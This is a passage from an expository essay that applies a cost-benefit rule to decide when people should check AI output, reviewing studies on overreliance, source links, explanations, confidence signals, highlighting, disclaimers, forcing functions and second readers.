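e × d × L > k

Suppose a restaurant summary is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong answer costs the diner $10 in petrol and time. Checking would catch 80% of the errors but take 50 cents' worth of effort. The check would save 40 cents on average, which is less than the effort is worth, so the diner should skip it. Catching every error would raise the saving only to 50 cents, enough to break even, so better detection alone can't make the check worthwhile, but reducing the effort could.

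Suppose a wrong figure in a contract would cost a company $10,000. The AI gets the figure wrong 1% of the time, and a $20 check catches 60% of the errors. The check prevents $60 in losses on average, so the company should make it, even though the AI is more accurate here and the checker less so. The check would pay for itself as long as the checker caught more than 20% of the errors.

Wrong corrections can also reduce the saving from a check. If the company's checker also makes four correct figures in every thousand wrong, and each of these mistakes costs as much as an AI error, the saving falls from $60 to about $20, which barely covers the cost of checking.

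When checking takes too much effort, people can also decline to use the output. In the model in *AI-Augmented Research*, checking is never the best choice once it takes more than a certain amount of effort, and the reader should either trust the AI or ignore it.

Users also decide how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to sort out if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if drafts are wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, a well-informed worker keeps looking until the chance of letting an error through has fallen to 0.85%. A model that is wrong 2% of the time therefore saves time compared with one that is wrong 20% of the time, but the finished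 work is no more accurate.

When an improvement in the model fails to show up in the finished work, users may have sensibly taken the benefit as saved time rather than become careless. The exact result depends on the shape Lijo assumes for the search, and on workers knowing the true error rate, which ordinary users rarely do. If drafts are wrong more than 8.5% of the time, a worker who thinks the model is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes on each task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once later repairs are included. A worker who underestimates the model's accuracy by the same factor loses only seven minutes.

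Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate.

The rule applies to each output separately, so people gain most if they can tell which outputs are risky. Ahuja estimated that to keep errors below 1%, a human would have to review every output from tools that gave no sign of their confidence, but only 49% of outputs from tools that cited sources and stated a confidence level. That saving held up on new cases in 17 of 20 set-ups. In the other three, the outputs that the reviewer would have skipped contained too many errors.

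### Who pays when nobody checks

Suppose people use the restaurant summary a million times a day and never check it. At an average loss of 50 cents per use, they lose $500,000 a day. Checking every time would leave them worse off, because the checks would cost $500,000 and the errors they missed would cost another $100,000. Each user is therefore right to skip the check, but the total loss is still large enough to be worth preventing. If the provider could remove a fifth of the errors by comparing opening hours with the restaurants' own listings, users would save $100,000 a day, and the comparison would be worth making if it cost less than that. Lawyers and economists have long argued that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it.

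But the provider may not do it, since the $100,000 isn't its own money. Users have the same problem whenever an error harms someone else. For a user who bears none of the loss, *L* is zero, so checking isn't worthwhile at any error rate. In the contract example, an employee who spent $20 worth of their own time on the check would have to bear at least a third of the loss for it to be worthwhile to them. Professional duty, pride and fear of dismissal all add to the employee's private *L*, which is presumably why people check work that isn't theirs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the worker and the institution as having separate interests, which seems right for any deployer that expects busy staff to do the checking.

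*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) compares user checking with paying for a better model. In its numerical example, a cheap model is wrong 20% of the time before any checking, and a model with six times the fee is wrong 13% of the time. The cheap model with more checking is better for everyone taken together until high-stakes users, who lose a lot from a wrong answer, make up about 26% of the market. Beyond that, the better model is worth its fee. The threshold depends entirely on the invented numbers, but the example illustrates how a minority with a lot to lose can justify a more accurate model for everybody.

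### Whether people weigh costs and benefits

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) uses a similar calculation to explain why people ignore computer security advice. Following such advice takes every user some effort every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the advice saves time overall only if following it takes each user less than a second a day.

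Herley then applied this to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. If 0.37% of users fall victim each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses 2.22 minutes a year. Someone who inspects web addresses for a minute a day spends 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. Banks also refunded most of the stolen money, so users had even less to gain from checking. Herley concluded that users who reject the advice are behaving rationally. He said the experts who write it weigh it against the worst case and ignore the time it takes users. He did not think all security advice was bad, and he complained that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed.

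Like this security advice, a notice under every chatbot answer telling people to check it asks for the same effort each time, without indicating which answers are likely to be wrong. But AI errors are far more common than phishing losses were. Fewer than one user in 250 fell victim to phishing in a year, whereas a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time gives someone who asks one question a day a wrong answer about every three weeks. Many checks of AI output will therefore be worth the effort, unlike most security advice.

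Herley showed that people were better off ignoring the advice, but not that they ignored it for that reason. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time.

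When people saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking was easy. The researchers then made checking easier by drawing the AI's route on the maze, so that people could see when a wrong route ran through a wall. With the route drawn, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve unaided, but there was no clear difference in the others. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and did no better than the suggested exit alone. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

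Overreliance is therefore at least partly a choice, and people make it less often when checking takes less effort or mistakes have worse consequences. Mazes suit this theory unusually well, though, because a line through a wall proves that the answer is wrong, and few sentences in a doctor's draft can be checked so conclusively.

Some of the evidence from chatbots fits less well. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit should have made checking harder, but people followed wrong answers about as often with it as without it. In the warm-chatbot experiment, most people checked either every question or none, which suggests they weren't weighing each answer separately. People probably respond to effort and stakes in a general way and then settle into a habit. If so, a designer who makes one check easier may have to wait for the habit to change.

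### What researchers have measured

Error rates are the best-measured quantity, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to compare 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of the consultations. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something that the transcript did not support. The doctors rated 44% of these as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) should have been reflected in the notes but were left out, and 16.7% of these omissions were major.

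A designer who put 1.47% into the formula would badly underestimate the problem, because a doctor signs whole notes. The 450 notes contained 84 major inventions and 286 major omissions, or about four major errors for every five notes, though some notes may have had several and others none.

The number of errors depended heavily on the instructions given to the model. One set of instructions led to 25 major inventions and 47 major omissions in 25 notes, while another led to two major inventions and no major omissions in the same number of notes. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and were improving prompts for their own product. Newer models probably do better, so 1.47% is not a general error rate for AI notes. Omissions may still outnumber inventions in newer models, however. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors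 who commented on AI summaries of patients' records also reported missing or confusing information more often than inventions, even though readers can report only the omissions they notice.

The best figures on how long checking takes come from programming. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a study in which programmers spent 22.4% of their session time on verification. *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) found a similar share among programmers who use screen readers. They spent 11.7 of 61.1 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses, more than on any other activity. Screen recordings in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) show that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead reviewed output, wrote prompts and waited.

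Time spent checking is a poor measure of how much the check catches. According to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of the scientists surveyed checked AI-written code by running it to see that it worked, 19.4% read it and 2.8% used a suite of tests. Running the code can miss mistakes, because a program can compute the wrong average without producing an error message.

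Doctors' editing time is less certain. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a largely rural American health system. They trained models on nearly all of them and compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to a few hundred messages. A second AI model matched the two texts sentence by sentence to estimate how much a clinician would have to add and delete.

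The best drafts would have cut this editing by 25% to 26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have cut it by 24%, so much of the editing reflects differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI. But some edits matter a great deal. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a draft that suggested a change of diet to a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea. The doctor instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special training or instructions did so in 2% of their drafts.

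Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses in the Dartmouth article that editing 75% of a draft can take longer than writing from scratch, and that drafts will help substantially only when doctors edit less than 30%. If his percentages are comparable with the study's, even the best drafts are close to the point where they save no time. But the study didn't time anyone editing a draft. In the live trials covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

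### The quantities that remain uncertain

The checking rate is hard to observe because a usage log would record an approval as a completed review whether or not the person had examined the output. Six of the ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed coding agents' plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them pass. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

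Detection rates come mostly from small experiments with planted errors, and they are probably lower in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. The rule often gives the same result despite this uncertainty. If the checker in the contract example caught only a third of the errors, as the doctors did with planted errors in patient messages, the check would still save $33 and cost $20. Much less is known about how often people change correct output to something wrong, or how often two checkers miss the same error, and either rate could reverse the result.

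Losses are the hardest to estimate, because a rare disaster can outweigh thousands of trivial mistakes and may never occur in a trial. The greater the possible loss from an error, the more accurate a model has to be before anyone can safely stop checking it, and the longer it takes to prove that accuracy. Lijo calculates that someone has to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that a model is wrong less than 0.85% of the time. A threshold of 0.01% would take about 30,000 drafts without an error, and the provider might well replace the model before the audit was finished.

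## Presenting output so that errors are easier to see

A provider can change how a tool displays its output without changing the model. A good display can raise the checking rate by prompting people to look, or raise the detection rate by showing them the evidence. It can also make each check easier, so that more checks are worth the effort. But the same links, reasons and scores that help a careful reader can reassure a careless one, and designers can't tell which effect will be stronger without testing the display on people.

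### Source links and quoted passages

Many chatbots and search tools put links under an answer to show where it came from. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested such links on 308 people. Each person got eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI assistant had answered every question, half of them wrongly. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links led to real pages, which were mostly accurate and relevant.

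| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

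Adding links to a bare answer led people to accept about 6 percentage points more of the right answers and 10 points fewer of the wrong ones, so they had become more discerning and not just more suspicious. They spent 1.39 minutes on each wrong answer, compared with 0.89 without links. But they still accepted two thirds of the wrong answers, even though a link usually led to a page that could have corrected them.

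The 308 participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of the cases where they had any; 189 of them never opened a link, and 45 did so every time. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a link still missed most questions, but they answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't open one. Careful people may click more, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

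Click rates depend heavily on the setting. When Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, the click rate was 63.8%. In an earlier online experiment by some of the same researchers, people opened a link for about a third of the answers but said they had relied on reading the links for about two thirds. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the link. All of these rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday searches, because the participants had been given questions to answer correctly.

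A link can affect readers even if they don't open it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, so nobody could open its source icons. Answers with icons alone got the highest average accuracy rating, 3.79 out of 5, though the lead over other displays was small enough to be due to chance. One of the eight people the researchers interviewed said that a link makes it seem as if the system "went in and did research".

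Quoting the relevant passage beside the answer saves the user from opening a page and searching it. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred this to bare links because it showed which part of the source the answer was based on. But a quotation can fail to reveal a mistake, because the system that made the mistake also picks the passage. In the earlier example, the system might accurately quote the Monday opening hours from the wrong restaurant's page. The diner could notice the error only if the quotation included the restaurant's address.

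### Explanations

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations without links made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. This happened even though bad reasons might have helped people spot a bad answer. The explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer, from about two thirds to 28%.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their standard is demanding because a person working with the AI has to do better than either would alone. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, the pair met the standard. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not meet it, and in the remaining three, people did just as well without the explanation.

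Their ideal example is a maze like those in the experiment described earlier, where a drawn route is easy to check. Most explanations in their list instead show which factors influenced the AI, such as the words that led it to call a review fake. The reader can't tell from these whether the review *is* fake. Similarly, in the ibuprofen draft, "Ibuprofen is a common treatment for knee pain" is true and supports the draft but doesn't reveal the danger, whereas "current medicines: warfarin" lets the doctor see it at once.

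Fok and Weld knew the studies' results when they sorted them, so the neat split is weaker evidence than it looks. The later experiment by Kim and colleagues is a fairer test. The assistant alone was right 50% of the time, and people in a pilot study did worse than that on every question. The figures in the table average to 44.5% accuracy for people given bare answers, 47.7% with explanations, 52.6% with links, and 51.5% with both explanations and links. People beat the assistant only when they had links, which let them check the answer. Fok and Weld would predict this, but the margins are small enough to be chance.

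Another result shows the limits of the theory. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People still accepted 69.7% of the answers with self-contradicting explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The three questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways. An explanation that makes checking easy can raise the detection rate, but only if readers do the checking.

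Removing explanations isn't clearly an improvement either. People caught the most errors when they saw links without an explanation, but they also rejected more correct answers than people who saw both. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, links alone would give better results overall only if the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. Current tools are right much more often than that on most everyday questions. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues suggest putting the sources above the explanation, so that people notice the sources before they are satisfied with the explanation.

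### Statements of uncertainty

A chatbot can say that it is unsure, which should help people decide when to check its answers. In an experiment published in 2024, some of the same researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI. The others saw AI answers, half of them wrong, based on real answers from Microsoft's Copilot. For one of these groups, half of the answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Everyone could use the web.

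People who saw no expressions of doubt got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person wording raised this to 72.8% and impersonal wording to 67.9%, though the latter increase could be due to chance. People without AI scored 74.2%, so the warnings at best offset the errors caused by a very unreliable assistant.

When the AI was right, however, doubt worded impersonally lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, and doubt worded in the first person lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. People who saw the first-person wording were also less willing to use the system in future. A provider may therefore lose customers if its chatbot admits doubt and a competitor's doesn't, even if its chatbot serves them better.

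Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those introduced by "I'm pretty confident it's". Every figure the paper lists is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact order of the phrases is not reliable. The gap between doubt and confidence, however, is far too large to be chance. It is also far larger than in the medical experiment, perhaps because the expression of doubt there was followed by a full and fluent answer.

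People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though numbers look more precise than phrases. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One interviewee thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

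In the large experiment, the researchers attached high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. This difference is tiny, but the difference between right and wrong answers was no larger, so the confidence signal affected ratings about as much as correctness did. People rated a screenshot, and the experiment didn't measure whether they went on to check anything.

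### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A warning about a whole answer leaves the user to find the problem. Highlighting the particular word or number that may be wrong, much as a spellchecker does, should make users more likely to find errors as well as more likely to check for them.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, with either ordinary web search or an AI search tool. The AI users took about half as long and did equally well on easy pairs. On a pair where the AI tended to give the wrong cargo space, 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of ordinary search users. The two groups still rated their tools as equally reliable.

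In a second experiment, 120 people used AI search. One group saw plain text, another saw low-confidence measurements in red, and a third also saw high-confidence ones in green. On the difficult pair, 26% of the first group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Highlighting helped mainly because people who saw red asked the tool again before deciding.

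This is one of the largest improvements that any display has produced, but the researchers set up favourable conditions. They fed the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the difficult pair. The errors therefore tended to appear in red, and a second query usually returned the right number. Even in these conditions, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. Real tools often assign high confidence to wrong answers and repeat them when asked again.

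A language model writes one small piece of text at a time and assigns each possible piece a probability. The tool marked a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar method on computer code and found that it didn't help. Thirty programmers corrected AI-written code with no highlights, with highlights on the pieces the model had given the lowest probabilities, or with highlights on the pieces programmers were most likely to edit. Only the last kind made them faster and their edits better targeted.

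A low probability can mean that several choices would be fine. A programmer can give a variable any of a dozen sensible names, so each one has a low probability even though none is wrong. In one example, the model's probabilities drew attention to a function's name, but the error was a "1" that should have been "-1". The same kind of signal worked better for a car's cargo space, perhaps because cargo space has only one correct value.

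To make the successful highlights, Vasconcelos and colleagues had nine other programmers correct the same AI-written code, with six working on each task, and recorded which pieces they changed. A tool provider wouldn't have such corrections for new code and would have to predict them from records of past edits, which would presumably be less accurate.

### When the signal misses the error

When a tool marks any of its output as doubtful, users will reasonably check the rest less. In the earlier example, doctors examined 80% of 1,000 drafts and let 26 of the 50 wrong ones through. Suppose the tool now marks doubtful drafts. Doctors examine every marked draft and catch 80% of the errors in them, but they examine only 20% of the unmarked drafts and catch 60% of the errors in those they examine.

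If the tool marks 35 of the 50 wrong drafts, doctors catch about 30 and let 20 through. They also examine about 300 drafts instead of 800, even if the tool wrongly marks a tenth of the sound ones. But if the tool marks only 15 of the wrong drafts, doctors catch about 16 and let 34 through, which is worse than having no marks. With these invented numbers, the tool has to mark about 53% of the wrong drafts before its marks reduce the number that get through.

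Researchers call a confidence score calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that answers labelled 85% are right 85% of the time. To help users find errors, the score also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time could label every answer "95%" and be perfectly calibrated, but the labels wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

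Any signal based on the model's uncertainty will miss some errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a model can generate a sentence about the weather with high confidence without having any current weather data. The diner's mistaken opening hours might also go unmarked, because they are correct for another restaurant with the same name.

So far, the experiments give little sign that marking some answers as doubtful makes unmarked errors more convincing. In the 2024 medical experiment, the researchers attached doubt to answers at random, so many wrong answers carried none. People who saw first-person doubt on other answers got 43.6% of these questions right, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any doubt. For people who saw impersonal doubt, the figure was 32.8%. If anything, first-person doubt seems to have made people more careful in general. But they answered only eight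 questions, too few to learn to depend on a signal. A doctor who finds month after month that unmarked drafts are fine has much more reason to stop reading them.

Marking more output would catch more errors, and Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence signals should err on the side of caution. In their experiment, trust fell most when an answer labelled with high confidence turned out to be wrong. However, they also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. If a tool marks half of its correct output, users will also learn that the marks mean very little.

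### Plainer output

If polish makes people less careful, a provider could remove some of it. It might show drafts as ordinary text, without headings, bold type or a cheerful greeting, so that they look unfinished. The best evidence for this is the tentative finding from the warm-chatbot experiment that people accept fewer wrong answers when the tone is neutral.

Cutting content as well as decoration is riskier. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, giving bare answers instead of answers with explanations lowered agreement with wrong answers by less than 5 points, but lowered agreement with right answers by 11. Several people said that one-sentence answers felt incomplete or hard to trust. They were reacting to brevity, which is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

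Some formatting also helps people check. A table of doses lets a doctor compare each one with the patient's record, while the same doses in a paragraph are easy to skip. It makes sense to remove decoration that only makes the output look careful, and to keep any layout that puts a claim next to its evidence.

### Disclaimers

The easiest measure to add is a permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes. It may help newcomers who don't know this, but most users already do. In a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 81% had come across inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. Only 39 people said they never checked, and only 14 said they always did. For these users, a notice to check answers mostly repeats what they already believe.

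A permanent notice also can't show users which answers to check. Warren and colleagues' experiment didn't test disclaimers, but all of its medical answers advised the reader to consult a healthcare professional, including a wrong one that gave five times the correct starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. People rated medical answers as slightly less accurate than answers about gardening or mathematics, though the topic alone, without the advice, could explain this. Among those who saw a confidence signal, there was no clear evidence that they were any better at telling right from wrong medical answers.

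Repetition probably weakens whatever effect a notice has, because people gradually stop responding to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Psychologists call this habituation. The programmer who had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter" at every request for confirmation described something similar, even though those requests, unlike a line of grey text, required a keystroke.

People may also discount a warning if they think it serves the provider. A few participants in the 2024 medical experiment thought the AI expressed doubt to avoid responsibility or because its makers had restricted it from giving medical advice. They said this about warnings attached to particular answers, and a notice under every answer gives users even more reason to see it as a formality.

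### Choosing a display, and what no display can show

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* sorts these measures under three goals: giving users a realistic idea of what the AI can do, signaling when they need to verify its output, and making verification easy. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, derived the goals from obstacles they had seen in several studies. The framework places disclaimers under the first goal, highlighting under the second, and sources and explanations under the third. It is guidance and doesn't prove that any of these measures work. It warns that many can backfire and tells product teams to test them on users.

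Designers can use the goals to work out what a particular tool lacks. If doctors read every draft but miss the drug interaction, the tool should show the medication list, because another warning won't help. If they never open the list, moving it beside the draft may help more than making it longer or more detailed. A test should include sound drafts as well as faulty ones, so that it also reveals under-reliance.

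All of these displays work on what the output contains, so they do little to reveal omissions. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that answers food scientists' questions from a database of published findings. In an early version, someone who asked why spinach is good for gout would see a table of the terms the system had looked up. The table listed gout but not spinach, and the user had to notice the missing row. The finished tool shows the evidence before the answer and lets users trace and correct the search. Some of the six researchers who tried it spotted gaps in the database, but only because they already knew what should have been there.

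A drafting tool could make some omissions visible by marking up the patient's message instead of the reply. It could link each symptom and question in the message to the sentence in the reply that addresses it, and highlight any without a link. The line about the patient's black stools would then be highlighted, with no answer beside it. An AI system would make the links and could get them wrong, so this display would need the same testing as the others. It also wouldn't help if the patient had never mentioned the stools. As Lee and colleagues found, users can't check for information that is missing from both the evidence in front of them and their own knowledge.

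## Changing the steps of the check

A user can ignore even a good display and click "send". Designers can also change what the user must do before accepting an output, or give part of the check to another person or software. Some of these measures slow people down, and people are good at finding ways around them.

### Judging before seeing the answer

One forcing function makes users commit to their own answer before they see the tool's. The doctor replying to the patient on warfarin might first have to type a line such as "paracetamol, no anti-inflammatories". A draft recommending ibuprofen would then contradict what the doctor had just written.

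Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forcing functions before chatbots were common. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and reasons immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

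When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with a forcing function and 64% of the time without one. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with a forcing function and 8% without. People without the AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing functions made no clear difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people with forcing functions also relied less on the AI's correct suggestions.

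On average, people in this experiment found the forcing functions more complex. They also wanted to use the system slightly less (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), but that difference could be due to chance. They liked working without any AI least. These ratings only partly support the claim that people most dislike the designs that work best, though researchers often cite the experiment as showing this.

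Later results are mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, but the difference was not significant. Those without AI scored 75%. These averages reveal little about the cases where the AI was wrong, which is where judging first is supposed to help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

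Users who form their own answer before seeing the AI's can also become attached to a wrong one. The clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tended to anchor on the diagnoses they had made before seeing the AI's list. A doctor who has already typed "take ibuprofen" will probably find it harder to accept a draft that correctly advises against it.

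For longer pieces of writing, a tool can ask the user for a position instead of a full answer. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write about the four-day working week. One group used a chatbot that would not write text for them until their essay contained a position and a supporting argument. Everyone then looked for errors in AI-written passages on the same subject. The group with the restricted chatbot checked these passages faster than people who had used an ordinary one, with comparable accuracy, but they had spent longer writing, so the total time hardly changed.

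In everyday tools, changing the order of items on the page may have a similar effect without adding a step. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon products with customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. A search engine could put a restaurant's own listing above the AI summary, though people save less time when they reach the summary last.

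### Pauses, and adapting to the user's trust

A forced pause is easy to build because the tool only has to disable a button for a few seconds. But a ten-second pause on each of 100 drafts takes about 17 minutes, most of which the doctor spends looking at correct drafts. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore tried intervening only when users' trust in the AI was unusually high or low.

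In one set of experiments, laypeople answered 30 science questions and doctors diagnosed 30 cases. For each one, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and made a final choice. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Although the doctors judged every case themselves first, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

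The adaptive version gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason measured inappropriate reliance, which is the rate at which people accepted wrong answers plus the rate at which they rejected right ones. Across their three settings, giving supporting reasons at low trust reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38%, and giving opposing reasons at high trust reduced it by 19% to 36%. Giving everyone supporting reasons all the time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

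A ten-second pause at high trust also reduced overreliance on the science questions. At low trust, the researchers showed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, which had little effect. The message would also be deceptive in a real product, since the AI was doing no extra thinking.

These are promising results from small groups of 20 or 30 people, but the method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. The participants reported their trust after every question and always found out whether the AI had been right. A doctor with 100 messages won't rate the tool after each one and seldom learns which drafts were wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the interaction instead, but their methods were poor at detecting high or low trust. It might be more practical to add a pause only when someone approves drafts faster than anyone could read them, but the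 experiments did not test this.

### Written reasons and item-by-item confirmation

Many writing assistants offer to apply all their suggestions at once. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, found that making users accept or reject each suggestion separately achieved almost nothing by itself. They gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a theory with made-up references. Of the students who could accept everything with one choice, 32% did so, and 31% of those who had to decide on each suggestion also accepted all eight.

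A third group also had to write a brief reason for each decision. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, compared with 65% and 81% for students who only clicked. Having to give reasons therefore helped students tell flawed suggestions from sound ones, rather than making them reject more of both. All of the students had seen a notice that AI content can include mistakes, so this improvement was in addition to any effect of the notice.

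Among students who didn't accept everything, having to write reasons raised the median time for the eight decisions from about two minutes to almost five, or 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Many reasons were also nearly empty. Students accepted flawed suggestions with reasons like "worth adding" and "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected all the flawed ones with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Such reasons are poor evidence of careful checking, even though having to write them changed what students did. The students also did this only once, in class, and might take less care if they had to do it many times.

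A tool can also ask the user questions about the output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained an error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group got no questions.

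The paper's abstract recommends the questions about assumptions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance. People who got them overrelied significantly less than people who got the what-if questions, but not significantly less than the control group. In an analysis that allowed for differences between participants, they were less accurate than the control group. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful even though people who got them overrelied more, so their opinions were a poor guide to what worked.

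General questions about the AI's reasoning may direct people's attention to the wrong place. For the patient on warfarin, the tool would probably do better to ask which of her medicines could react with ibuprofen, because the doctor can't answer that without looking at her medication list.

### A second reader

A second person can check the output and its sources without seeing the first person's verdict. But two qualified readers may miss the same error because neither looks up the claim. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that did not exist. The trial court relied on those cases in its order, which an appeal court later vacated. Invented references have also passed peer reviewers at leading conferences. In both settings, the second reader may well have assumed that the author had checked the references. Giving the second reader a different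 task from the first reader's, such as opening every citation, would help.

AI systems are cheaper second readers than people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93, so different systems evidently miss different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

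Litvak didn't count false alarms, however. Combining the systems' lists of errors also combines their false alarms, and someone has to sort through them. That person may use up much of the time the systems saved, or start dismissing objections without reading them.

### Automatic checks before display

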